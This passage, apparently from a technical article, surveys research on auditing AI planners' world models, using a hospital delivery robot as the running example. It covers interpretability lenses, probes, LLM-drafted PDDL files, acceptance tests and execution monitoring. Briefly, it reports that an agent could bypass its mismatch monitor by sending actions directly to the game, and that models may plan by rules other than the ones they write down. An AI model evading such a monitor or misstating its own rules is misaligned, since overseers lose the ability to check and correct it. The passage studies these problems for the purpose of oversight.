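Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how strongly the activations pointed towards "spider" and "ant", swapped the two values and left everything else unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, swapping made the expected new answer the most likely one in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for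 "spider" is unlikely to have contained some of the answer "8", because swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did.

Another experiment distinguishes information that is merely present in the activations from information the model uses more clearly than any other in this area. The model read a passage in Spanish and performed one of four kinds of task. In each case, the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" in the activations with that of "French".

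| Task | Does "Spanish" appear in the lens? | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Yes | The answer becomes "French" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | Yes | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | None; the text continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | None; the answer is still right |

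Results were similar across eight passages. An auditor who correctly detected "Spanish" in the model's activations while it was continuing a passage would be wrong to conclude that this determined the language of the continuation.

The lens can also miss something the model responds to. The model could break lines of text at about the right length without any number appearing in the lens. The count appeared only when the researchers asked for it or for something that depended on it. So even if the hospital's planner never shows a word for temperature, it might still respond to temperature through some more routine process.

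Gurnee and colleagues list further limits. The lens finds only concepts with a one-token name, and the part of the activations it describes accounts for less than 10 per cent of their variation. It also lists words without the relations between them. For the hospital robot it might show "sample", "lift" and "warm", but not whether the lift or the sample is warm, or whether one warms the other. A PDDL action consists mainly of such relations. The researchers consider the lens useful for finding hidden reasoning but don't claim it is enough to monitor a model.

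The method also requires access to the planner's weights. A hospital could apply it independently to an open-weight planner but would have to rely on the developer for a proprietary one. *J-Space*, a blog post about the lens, reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Preconditions and effects in a fine-tuned planner

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) is the study closest to an audit of a PDDL file. The researchers trained the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to write plans for Blocksworld and for a simplified delivery domain in which an aeroplane carries packages between cities. Some copies learned from random sequences of valid actions, some from random sequences that never returned to an earlier state, and some from a classical planner's plans. All solved 97 to 100 per cent of new problems similar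 in size to those used in training.

The researchers stopped each plan at a random step, added every conceivable next action, valid or not, and recorded the activations. One set of probes predicted whether the action was valid, meaning that all its preconditions held, and was almost perfect from the middle layers onwards. Another set predicted which facts would be true after the action, with uneven results. In Blocksworld, these probes could tell whether the robot arm would be empty but were poor at predicting which block would be on which. In the delivery domain, they did worst on where each package was, the counterpart of `sample-at`. The researchers conclude that the models recovered the rules of these domains only in part. They add that the balance of the probes' training examples may explain some of the pattern, since the arm was empty in roughly half of them.

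They also checked whether the model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. The table shows how often it did.

| Training plans | Blocksworld | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 82% |
| Random, with no repeated states | 36% | 33% |
| From a classical planner | 9% | 4% |

The validity probes were almost perfect for all three, so an auditor could get opposite impressions from the activations and the low-scoring output. The low score doesn't show that the model misjudges preconditions, because a model trained on a planner's output has little reason to give a valid but unhelpful action a high probability.

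On larger problems, with six to ten blocks instead of three to five, the models trained on ordinary random sequences never reached the goal, but the probes could still distinguish valid actions from invalid ones. Good probe scores therefore didn't mean that a model could plan. Emami and colleagues didn't alter the activations, so it remains unknown whether their models use the information the probes detected.

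### What it takes to match one line about the lift

A validity probe can report that the robot may take the lift now, but not why. In the PDDL file, the reasons are in one line:

```
:precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (lift-links ?from ?to))
```

To get comparable evidence from a network, an auditor could combine the methods above:

1. Train a probe to tell when a lift ride is possible.
2. Change one fact at a time in the input, such as the robot's location, the lift link or the staff card, and note which changes alter the probe's answer.
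3. Train a probe for each of those facts, alter the fact in the activations, and check whether the planner stops proposing the ride.
4. For the effect, find the robot's predicted location after the ride, alter it, and check whether the next action suits the new location.

Nobody has yet reported all four steps for a planner like the hospital's. If all four succeeded, the auditor would have good evidence that the network uses both preconditions on the rides tested. The line in the file covers every ride between any two places, and the planner checks no preconditions beyond those listed there. The list for the network would contain only the facts that the auditor thought to vary, and the network might use some other process in situations outside the test, as seems to happen late in a game of Othello.

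Evidence from activations can still help show whether a planner that ignores the required temperature represents it at all, which paired requests don't settle. Suppose a probe can read the required temperature from a late layer much better than from a network with random weights, but altering the representation in that layer leaves the plan unchanged. The planner then probably represents the temperature without using it, although it might use another copy elsewhere. If the probe fails, the auditor learns less, because the temperature may be represented in a form that nobody has probed for.

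Correcting an error is also harder in the network than in the file, where a single edit is enough. Bush and colleagues had to add the same numbers to the Sokoban agent's activations at every step to keep it off the short route.

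## Having a language model write the domain model down

When the world model is a network, finding one precondition about the lift takes several experiments. The hospital could instead have a language model write the precondition in a file. The language model drafts a domain model in PDDL or program code, and people and software correct the draft. A separate planner, rather than the language model, then chooses the robot's actions by searching with the corrected model.

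In an invented example, the hospital describes the delivery job in a paragraph, lists the robot's three actions and asks for a PDDL file. The draft contains this action:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?s - sample ?p - place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?p) (sample-at ?s ?p)
                     (tray-empty) (in-cool-box ?s))
  :effect (and (carrying ?s)
               (not (sample-at ?s ?p))
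               (not (tray-empty))))
```

The hospital's description did not mention temperature, so the language model added `(in-cool-box ?s)` itself. The line is too strict because it stops the robot from ever carrying a sample that must stay at room temperature. Laboratory staff who read the line can point out this problem.

### Who checks what

| Step | Done by | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
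| Describe the job and list the actions | Hospital staff | None |
| Draft the predicates, preconditions and effects | Language model | None |
| Check syntax and types | VAL | Misspelt keywords, arguments of the wrong kind |
| Look for facts that no action uses or produces | Consistency checker | Actions that don't fit together |
| Restate each action in ordinary sentences | Language model | None, and it may add some |
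| Read the sentences and object | Hospital staff | False or missing preconditions and effects |
| Edit the file | Language model | The errors that others have reported |
| Search for a plan | Classical planner | Goals that the file makes unreachable |
| Try the plan out | Simulator or robot | Actions that fail in practice |

VAL, the consistency checker and the planner can't compare the file with the hospital. Only the staff and the trial runs do that.

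Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024), in *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, ran automatic consistency checks before the human review, so that people would have less to correct. GPT-4 drafted five models for each of five domains. Its first drafts for changing a car's wheel contained between 92 and 162 errors. After repeated corrections, 24 of the 25 drafts passed the checks, but the planner still could not reach the goal in five of the 25.

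Their checker also gives the language model suggested repairs, some of which could remove a real requirement. If no action produces a fact in the goal, the suggested repairs are to drop the fact if it is unnecessary, add it to an action's effects, or create an action that produces it. Suppose the hospital's goal requires a chilled sample and no action chills anything. The language model could drop the requirement or invent a chilling action that the robot cannot perform, and the file would pass this check either way.

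Feedback from a planner carries a similar risk. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery problem in which the language model left out a link between two places. The planner found no plan, and its feedback led the language model to add the link. That repair is right if the link exists, but if the hospital's lift is out of service, the same repair would give the planner a route that the robot can't use.

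### The first experiments with GPT-4

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) proposed this division of labour and tested it on three domains. They asked GPT-4 to define one action at a time. Each prompt contained a description of the domain and the action, two example actions from Blocksworld, and a list of the predicates GPT-4 had defined so far.

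They went through all the actions twice, because a predicate that GPT-4 defined for one action could matter for another. For example, it might not define a predicate for whether a cupboard is shut until it wrote the action for opening one.

Graduate students who knew PDDL then marked every correction that the drafts needed:

| Domain | Actions | Errors by GPT-4 | Errors by GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
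| Household robot with one arm | 22 | 53 | More than 218 |
| Logistics | 6 | 2 | 38 |
| Changing a wheel | 13 | 4 | More than 94 |

Only three of GPT-4's 59 errors were syntax errors, the kind that VAL reports. The other 56 were factual errors, such as missing preconditions and effects. In one case, GPT-4 let the robot pick up an object without checking that nothing was stacked on top, although it already had a predicate for stacked objects.

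GPT-4 corrected all 56 errors after 59 messages in ordinary language, such as one pointing out that the robot can't pick up food after mashing it. Of the three extra messages, one repeated a complaint and two dealt with new errors that GPT-4 had introduced while fixing old ones.

The method has the language model restate the file in ordinary sentences so that people who don't know PDDL can check it. In the experiment, however, PDDL experts marked the errors. The results therefore show that GPT-4 could act on correct feedback, but they don't show that a porter who read the sentences would have given it.

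The researchers then compared three ways of planning on 27 household tasks and 21 logistics tasks:

| Planning method | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 plans alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 plans, and VAL reports errors for it to fix | 48% | 33% |
| A classical planner uses the corrected file | 95% | 100% |

GPT-4's prompt for planning described every precondition and effect, so missing information about the actions does not explain the model's poor results. The classical planner's few failures came from GPT-4's translation of users' requests into PDDL goals. The researchers supplied the starting states, which a hospital would have to obtain from sensors or records.

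### How often the translation is right

A file can parse and have a solution but still describe the wrong task. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They gave language models a correct domain file and a description of one job, and asked them to write the problem file, which contains the objects, starting state and goal. The models did not have to write any preconditions or effects, so the test covers the easier half of the work.

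Two problem files can look different but mean the same thing. If the hospital has only one sample, the goal `(sample-at s1 lab)` is equivalent to one that also requires `(tray-empty)`, because delivering the only sample always empties the tray. Zuo and colleagues wrote a program that adds such implied facts to each goal, turns the file into a graph of objects and facts, and looks for a one-to-one match with the graph of a reference file.

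Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1 per cent parsed and 94.4 per cent had a solution, but only 24.8 per cent were equivalent to the reference. The best model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 that the researchers had trained for the task, reached 34.2 per cent. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, August 2026) relies on these two figures when it calls specification the bottleneck in making language-model agents safe.

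The figures no longer describe the best models. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on samples of about 60 Planetarium problems. Each model had up to three attempts, with feedback from a parser, a planner, VAL and a language model acting as a critic.

| Model | Files with a solution | Files equivalent to the reference |
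|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in the 2024 test | 94% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The feedback explains little of the improvement, since the two strongest models were right on their first attempt in 93 and 97 per cent of cases. The newer problems were probably easier. They averaged about 18 facts, counting some problems from a second benchmark, while four-fifths of the problems in the full Planetarium dataset have more than 40. But GPT-4.1-mini still did badly on the same kind of sample, so the gap between it and the stronger models is real.

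Tasks that involve time or numbers are still harder to assess. On 60 problems of this kind, 93 to 100 per cent of the two strongest models' files passed the full set of checks, but only 7 to 25 per cent matched the reference. The comparison with the reference allowed for different names but not for different ways of expressing the same task, so many of the files that didn't match may have been correct.

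Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 files by hand and agreed with the critic's verdict on 13. The critic had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. A hospital that used a language model as the only judge of another model's file would therefore have little evidence that the file described its deliveries accurately.

### Testing the file by carrying out its plans

Another way to test a generated file, without needing a reference file, is to carry out the plans it produces. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) did this for domain and problem files that a language model had written together. The model received ordinary descriptions of the task, the objects, the starting state and the goal, along with the names of the actions. It had to supply the predicates, preconditions and effects.

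At each step, PDDLCoder lets the language model choose whether to edit the PDDL files, check their syntax, run a classical planner or ask a second language model to review the plan. The reviewer sees the description and the plan but not the PDDL, so well-written PDDL can't mislead it into approving a bad plan. At the end, another language model converts the plan into commands for a simulated environment. The plan passes if every action is possible there and the goal holds afterwards.

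The test had 106 problems from four domains, and all the methods below used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 89.6% |
| PDDLCoder without the plan reviewer | 68.9% |
| The language model plans directly, reasoning step by step | 74.5% |
| NL2Plan, the best earlier method of writing PDDL in the test | 45.3% |

Writing a file therefore beat direct planning only when a reviewer also looked at the resulting plans. The researchers ran each method once per problem, so they don't know how much the scores would vary between runs.

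Laule and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the generated files are equivalent to the originals. A successful plan tests only the actions it uses, and it can't reveal anything that both the simulated environment and the generated file leave out.

### Game rules as Python functions

Program code can express rules that are awkward to write in PDDL, such as those for dice rolls or hidden cards. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write the rules of ten games as Python functions. They call the result a code world model.

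| Function | What it returns | Counterpart for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Legal actions | The moves available in a state | Preconditions |
| Transition | The state after a move, and whether the game is over | Effects |
| Reward | Each player's score | Whether the sample arrived |
| Chance | The probability of each dice roll or card | How often the lift stalls |
| Observation | What each player can see | What the sensors record |

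A person can read and edit these functions, unlike MuZero's weights. For games with hidden cards, Gemini also wrote a function that proposes a hidden history consistent with what a player has seen. The method has five steps:

1. Play five games with random moves and record them.
2. Give Gemini the recordings and the rules in ordinary language, and ask for the functions.
3. Turn every recorded step into tests of whether the program predicts the right state, observation, reward and legal moves.
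4. Return the error messages from failed tests to Gemini and ask for a correction, up to 500 times.
5. Choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search over the finished program.

The researchers invented four of the games, so Gemini could not have seen code for them. Programs for the five games with no hidden information took between 2 and 17 calls to Gemini on average. On 10,000 new steps, they made no errors except in backgammon, where they were right 99.93 per cent of the time. The main failure was gin rummy, where the programs predicted only about three-quarters of new steps correctly even after 500 calls. The researchers attribute this to the game's complicated scoring.

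They then had the tree search play against Gemini, which chose its own moves. Gemini had the same rules and recordings. The arena did not show either player which moves were legal. A player forfeited by making an illegal move or failing to give a valid one in time.

| Game | Games won by the search, out of 200 | Wins because Gemini forfeited |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 |
| Generalised chess (new) | 200 | 189 |
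| Connect four | 200 | 3 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (new) | 182 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5, with 195 draws | 0 |

The search did at least as well as Gemini in nine of the ten games and lost only at Hand of war, a new card game. Some of these wins are weak evidence of how good the written rules were. The search beat Gemini at gin rummy because Gemini forfeited at least 99 per cent of the games, but the search itself forfeited 94 per cent against an opponent that searched with the true rules.

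Backgammon also produced an odd result. The search that used Gemini's program lost at least 92 per cent of its games against the same kind of search using the true rules, even though the program was 99.93 per cent accurate. Lehrach and colleagues do not explain this, and write that neither side clearly won any of these games.

### Whose assumptions the file contains

Guan and colleagues describe their domain model as "teased out of LLMs", which suggests that the file records assumptions already in the language model. If so, an auditor could read in a few lines what would otherwise take hundreds of paired requests to find. But the file could instead be a new artefact with its own assumptions, which may differ from those behind the language model's behaviour.

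The case for disclosure is strongest when the prompt contains little detail. If someone tells the language model only that the robot can heat food in a microwave, the model must have supplied any precondition in the draft. The cool-box line in the hospital's draft is an example of such a precondition.

Zuo and colleagues found that models often declared types for their objects even though the domain file in the prompt had no types. They conclude that the models were probably recalling other versions of these domains from their training data. An auditor could use such mistakes to learn which conventions a model tends to fall back on.

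However, much of a finished file comes from the prompts and from people's corrections. In the main test by Guan and colleagues, the prompts already stated some of the constraints, and people then reported 56 factual errors. The corrected parts of the file no longer reflected what GPT-4 had written, and GPT-4's weights did not change. Drafts can also differ. In five runs by Smirnov and colleagues on changing a wheel, GPT-4 listed between six and twelve actions.

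A language model may plan by different rules from the ones it writes down, which is a more serious problem for the disclosure reading. One of the domains in the *PDDLCoder* tests has a robot moving coloured rings between pegs. The description omits the rule that a ring can't move while another is on top of it. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 97 per cent of these problems when it planned directly, so its plans must nearly always have followed that rule. When it wrote PDDL without the reviewer, only 40 per cent of the resulting plans worked, and Laule and colleagues report that its files often failed to capture the rule. An auditor who read such a file would have missed an assumption that the model followed when it planned directly.

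Gemini wrote a program for the rules of generalised chess that made no errors in 10,000 test steps, but when it played the game itself, it forfeited 189 of 200 games. The comparison is not quite fair, because Gemini could correct its program after failed tests and had no such help during play. Some of the forfeits may also have come from the format of its moves or the time limit. Even so, an auditor who read the program could not assume that Gemini followed it when playing.

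A file can also leave out preferences that were never preconditions. Guan and colleagues saw the classical planner put a knife on a toaster, which the file allowed, while GPT-4's own plans rarely included such odd actions. In the hospital, a language model might avoid leaving blood on a radiator without being told to, but a classical planner will avoid it only if the file forbids or penalizes it.

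On this evidence, a generated file is best treated as a new artefact, although its first draft offers some clues about the language model that wrote it. The implications for an audit depend on which system controls the robot.

If the classical planner does the planning, the file contains the preconditions and effects it plans with, whether a language model or a nurse wrote them. The cool-box line, for example, blocks room-temperature samples either way. The auditor can read the file, check it against the hospital and prove properties of every plan it allows, just as they could if an engineer had written it.

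Language models may still do other jobs outside that file, and their assumptions don't appear in it. One may translate requests into goals, another may describe the starting state, and a third may turn the plan into commands. If the first translates "take this blood to the laboratory" into `(sample-at s1 lab)`, the goal requires only that the sample arrive. In the tests by Laule and colleagues, the model that converted plans into commands introduced errors into about 2 per cent of correct plans. The auditor has to test these models separately, with changed requests and known answers.

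If the language model controls the robot and the hospital asked for the file only to find out what the model assumes, the file may be as unfaithful as any stated reason. Its advantage over an answer in ordinary words is that software can compare it with what the model does. The auditor can use VAL to check the model's own delivery plans against the uncorrected first draft of the file. If a plan has the robot pick up a sample that is not in a cool box, the model does not consistently follow the precondition it wrote. If the draft allows something that the plans never include, the model may be relying on an assumption it left out. The comparison requires the first draft because later versions contain other people's assumptions.

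A system in which the language model proposes plans and VAL rejects those that violate the domain file needs both kinds of audit. The file limits which plans can pass, but the language model's unwritten assumptions still affect which of the permitted plans it proposes.

In all of these arrangements, it helps to record where each line came from. MAPGEN labelled its arbitrary scheduling choices so staff could tell them from the flight rules. The hospital could mark each precondition and effect as part of the original description, an addition by the language model, a correction by staff or a repair after an error message. The auditor could then take the lines that no person had asked for or reviewed, such as the one about the cool box, to the laboratory first.

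## When a written model passes its tests and is still wrong

Labelling the origin of each line helps the hospital review what is in the file, but it doesn't show which rules the language model left out, so the hospital has to find those by testing. A generated model usually has to pass an acceptance test before a planner may use it. The test replays recorded steps and checks that the model predicts every one. A model can pass and still be wrong about situations that the recordings don't contain.

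A planner may often reach situations that tests rarely cover. Suppose a delivery robot can't call the lift when its battery is below 10 per cent, and the model omits this. Short sequences of random actions rarely drain the battery, so a test based on them will probably miss the omission. A planner that fits as many deliveries as possible into a shift will drain the battery every evening.

### A rule that random games seldom reach

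In the single-author preprint *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) measured this effect in a small chess-like game from Lehrach and colleagues. A player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins, instead of the game ending in a draw.

The new rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games (about 2.5 per cent). It matters much more in skilled play, here meaning play by a program using Monte Carlo tree search. According to the preprint, the rule decides about half of skilled games. That figure looks too high, because only 43 per cent of skilled games reached the move limit in one of the preprint's measurements and 28 per cent in another.

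The acceptance test used about 40 random games, and a model passed if it predicted every move in them correctly. Aguilar Martín then had a planner using each model play against a planner using the true rules, counting draws as half a win.

| Planner's model | Who wrote it | Passed the test | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rules | Aguilar Martín | Not applicable | 0.495 |
| New rule missing | Aguilar Martín | Passes if the rule decides no sampled game | 0.404 |
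| New rule missing from the instructions | GPT-5.4-mini | 9 of 20 | 0.345 |
| All rules in the instructions | GPT-5.4-mini | 20 of 20 | 0.471 |

The main comparison, 0.404 against 0.495, covers 4,800 games, 2,400 for each figure, and involves no generated model. Aguilar Martín wrote the faulty model by hand so that it would differ from the true rules by only one omission. The difference of 0.091 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.065 to 0.117) is therefore the effect of that omission.

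The generated models show that the same failure can happen in practice. For all nine models that passed, the missing rule decided no game in the sample. In ten other cases the rule decided at least one sampled game, and none of those models passed. The nine that passed also did worse than the hand-written model, perhaps because they contained other errors.

The missing rule barely lowered prediction accuracy. Even on the positions the planner visited, a model without the rule was right at least 98 per cent of the time, because few of those positions were at the move limit.

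When the instructions were complete, Aguilar Martín found no such gap in three games, including the original chess-like one. Models that passed the test were also accurate or very nearly accurate on the positions the planner visited. In Connect Four, every added rule that a planner could exploit strongly also came up in at least 12 per cent of random games, so a test would soon have revealed a model that lacked it. Aguilar Martín showed that the gap can occur, but had to look for a game that would produce it.

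### The danger formula

Aguilar Martín expresses the expected harm as

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)^*N*.

Rarity is the probability that one random game reveals the missing rule, and *N* is the number of games in the test. The chance that none of them reveals it is (1 − rarity)^*N*, the same calculation as for a run of successful paired requests. Play cost is the drop in win rate if the faulty model gets through. With the measured play cost of 0.091, the formula gives:

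| Games in the test | Rarity 2.5% | Rarity 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.055 | 0.089 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | Below 0.001 | 0.033 |
| 3,000 | Below 0.001 | 0.005 |

A hundred games will probably test the more common rule but are unlikely to test the rarer one. To reduce the chance of missing a rule to 5 per cent, the test needs 119 games for the more common rule and 2,995 for the rarer one.

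An auditor who doesn't know that a rule is missing can't know how often it applies or how much harm its absence does, and so can't use the formula to calculate how dangerous a particular model is. The formula is more useful for working out which missing rules a test would probably have revealed. If a model predicts 100 random games perfectly, any missing rule that affects 3 per cent of games or more would have shown up with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The test gives little evidence about rarer rules, and leaving one out could do any amount of harm.

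An auditor who already suspects one part of the model can put an upper limit on the harm it could do without playing thousands of games. Aguilar Martín proves that the loss in play can't exceed the probability that the planner's search ever uses the faulty part during a game. Until it does, the faulty model makes the same predictions as a correct one, so the planner makes the same moves. The hospital could log how often its planner considers a lift ride with a low battery. If that happens on 1 per cent of jobs, an error about low batteries can spoil at most 1 per cent of them.

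The formula also assumes that a model gets corrected once the test exposes a missing rule. In the experiments, that often didn't happen.

### Skilled play, adversarial search and complete instructions

Aguilar Martín used Beacon, an artificial game with a hand-built faulty model, to test two better ways of finding errors. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1, and has to make eight safe moves. The safe move depends on the player's type, and any other move loses at once. Each survivor then guesses the opponent's type, which the opponent's moves have revealed. The faulty model computes the type correctly until the final round and then reverses it.

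Two random players both survive to the final round in about one of every 65,000 games, while two skilled players always do. A planner with the faulty model lost all 1,200 of its games.

| Test | Checks | Errors found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random games | 8,156 | 0 | Accept |
| 1,999 random games and one skilled game | 8,190 | 4 | Reject |
| Search that explores the deepest positions first | 34 | 2 | Reject |

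One skilled game showed that the model was wrong, which 2,000 random games had failed to do. A planner with the true rules played that game, because a planner using the faulty model might have avoided the situations the model gets wrong. The hospital has no planner with the true rules, but it could test its model on recordings of experienced porters and on trial runs of the planner's own plans, though each trial run would use a real delivery.

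The search doesn't need a skilled player, but Beacon is unusually easy to search because every unsafe move ends the game, leaving only one path to follow. In most games the number of positions grows too fast for a complete search, and an incomplete search that finds nothing doesn't prove anything about the positions it didn't reach.

A language model could fail to fix an error even after it was found. Aguilar Martín showed 54 real examples of the missing rule in action to GPT-5.4-mini and a larger version, and allowed up to 12 attempts to correct the error. Neither model worked out the rule. In a larger set of 120 runs, every final program lacked it, even when the sample almost certainly contained examples of it.

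The error messages seemed to be part of the problem, because they had left out the values the program should have predicted. Aguilar Martín added those values and ran the test 12 more times, and all 12 programs still lacked the rule. But when the instructions stated the rule, GPT-5.4-mini encoded it correctly on the first attempt.

Aguilar Martín concludes that these models translate the rules they are given but do not infer rules from examples. Almost all the evidence comes from one family of models, though five further runs with Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet gave the same result. Stronger models may do better. For the hospital, it is safer to have a person look at the failed predictions, work out what they have in common and add the rule to the instructions.

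A test can also miss errors in parts of the program it never calls. In another experiment, Aguilar Martín hid the centre square of a tic-tac-toe board from both players but left this out of the instructions. The generated program passed the usual test because it predicted every move correctly, but its function for what each player can see was right only 2 per cent of the time. If the hospital's program has a function for what the robot's sensors record, the hospital has to test that function separately.

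### Do agents need a written model?

Unlike the games in Aguilar Martín's study, those in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules by playing. The agent is scored out of 100 by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number people need the first time they play.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of one agent on the 25 public games. The first version had to keep a plain-language description of the game's rules. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated the game. The third received regular prompts to simplify that program. The fourth had a fixed layout for the program and tools for checking that it reproduced every recorded observation exactly. All four could write and run other code at any time.

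| Language model and reasoning effort | Text only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The checked version came first every time, sometimes narrowly, and used about two to three times as much computation as the text-only version. Requiring the GPT-5.5 agents to maintain a program without the checks made them slightly worse. A stronger language model or more reasoning often made a larger difference than any of the four designs.

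In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the text-only version completed all 183 levels and scored 96.0, compared with 98.8 for the checked version. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both released after the public games, so their training data may have included some of those games. Each version also played each game only once per setting, so luck could have a large effect on the scores. The checked version scored 4.8 on one game with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, but between 48 and 100 on the same game in its other three settings.

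The checks have the same weakness as the other acceptance tests. A program that reproduces every recorded observation may still be wrong about a part of the game that the agent hasn't reached. Rodionov makes this point and adds that the study can't separate the value of the checks from the value of the fixed layout and tools.

The text-only scores raise a different problem for an auditor, because an agent that can play almost as well without a maintained program may not rely on the program when it has one. The study did not track how the programs contributed to individual moves.

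### Does the agent act on its model?

A language model may plan by different rules from the ones it writes down, as with the coloured rings, and agents sometimes neglect even a perfect model. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models that understand images and text a copy of their environment, in which they could try an action before taking it. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, moving through rooms and solving Sokoban puzzles. The table shows four of the nine:

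| Model | Attempts in which it used the copy | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | More than 99% | 35% | 27% |

Access to the copy lowered the average success of six models, raised it slightly for two and did not change it for one. Instructing the models to try every action in the copy first made the results even worse. Qian and colleagues report that agents often repeated the same simulations without making progress or misread what they saw. Newer models may use such a tool better. But an audit of the copy's accuracy would have found no errors and revealed little about how these agents chose their actions.

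The obvious way to check whether the agent uses its model is to compare its actions with what the model permits. The hospital would record each action, the state at the time and the version of the file, then use VAL to list the actions whose preconditions did not hold. Each violation shows either that the agent did not follow the file or that its estimate of the current state differed from the recorded one.

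A record without violations is much weaker evidence that the agent uses the file. An accurate file permits everything the robot can physically do, so even an agent that never read it couldn't violate it. The auditor learns more by deleting a working lift link from the agent's copy of the file and checking whether the robot still plans to use the lift. The robot must be too far away to see that the lift works, and the auditor should run the test in a simulator or on a delivery that doesn't matter.

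The auditor can also check whether each action was sensible according to the file. When the robot is on the ward with an empty tray, the file allows it to pick up the sample or take the lift, but only picking up the sample begins the shortest plan. A classical planner can check this for every recorded decision. If the agent often takes permitted steps that don't bring it closer to the goal, it probably isn't planning with the file, or it is pursuing a different goal.

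A plan can satisfy every precondition and still be wrong. *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) tested SayCan, a method that lets a language model choose only among actions whose preconditions hold, on household tasks in a simulator. With a perfect check of the preconditions, all of SayCan's plans could be carried out, but people judged only 29 per cent correct. The paper's own method, also called CAPE, tells the language model which precondition its proposed action violates and asks for another action. In its best version, people judged 50 per cent of the plans correct, though 4 per cent could not be carried out. The language models were early ones, but checking preconditions still has this limit because it doesn't test whether an action serves the goal.

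### Comparing predictions with events

Even a model that passes every test can meet something new on the ward. Execution monitoring looks for such cases while the robot works:

1. Before each action, check its preconditions against the sensors.
2. Record which facts the file predicts will hold afterwards.
3. Carry out the action and read the sensors again.
4. If the prediction and the observation differ, stop and record both.

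If the robot tries to take the lift at nine in the evening without a staff card, the file predicts that it will be in the laboratory. The sensors show that it is still on the ward, so the monitor stops the plan. Replanning isn't enough, because the planner will use the same file and try the same lift again. Someone has to correct the file, or the monitor has to remove that lift link until a person has looked into it.

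*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an earlier ARC-AGI-3 agent that had a program of this kind. The program ran each planned action in both the agent's model and the real game, compared the two resulting screens cell by cell, and abandoned the plan at the first difference. The agent had instructions to treat any mismatch as an error in the model and fix it before continuing. But it could also avoid the comparison by sending actions directly to the game. The hospital could prevent a similar bypass by letting only the monitor send commands to the robot's motors.

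Monitoring also works for a planner with no written model, provided the planner states a prediction. In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to write a forecast before each action. The agent predicts whether the next test will pass and whether the command will run without an error, and adds whether it trusts the forecast. A program then compares the forecast with what happened. During training, the share of correct forecasts rose from 44 to 69 per cent.

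The agent also writes a one-sentence summary of the state of the code, such as which functions depend on the one it is about to change. Ge and colleagues first train the agent to imitate example summaries, but they leave the summaries out of later training on real outcomes because nothing checks them. An auditor can therefore measure how reliable the forecasts are but has no record for measuring the reliability of the summaries. In one mode, ANTE also uses the forecasts to choose actions. If the agent expects failure or doesn't trust its forecast, the system generates several alternative actions and takes the one with the best forecast.

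A mismatch alone doesn't show whether the file is wrong, a sensor has failed, or a porter has moved the sample. If the file gives probabilities, a single unexpected result may not indicate an error. Suppose it gives the lift a 2 per cent chance of stalling on each ride. One stall is no reason to change that figure, but if the figure were right, six or more stalls in 100 rides would happen only about 1.5 per cent of the time.

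Monitoring can compare only facts that the file predicts and the sensors record, so it would not detect a warm sample. It also reveals some errors too late. In Aguilar Martín's chess-like game, the faulty model predicts every move correctly until the last one, when it predicts a draw but the planner loses.

### What to retest after a change

Every correction produces a new model, and the old test results may not apply to it. With a written domain model, an auditor can often work out which ones still do:

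| Change to the file | What remains valid | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
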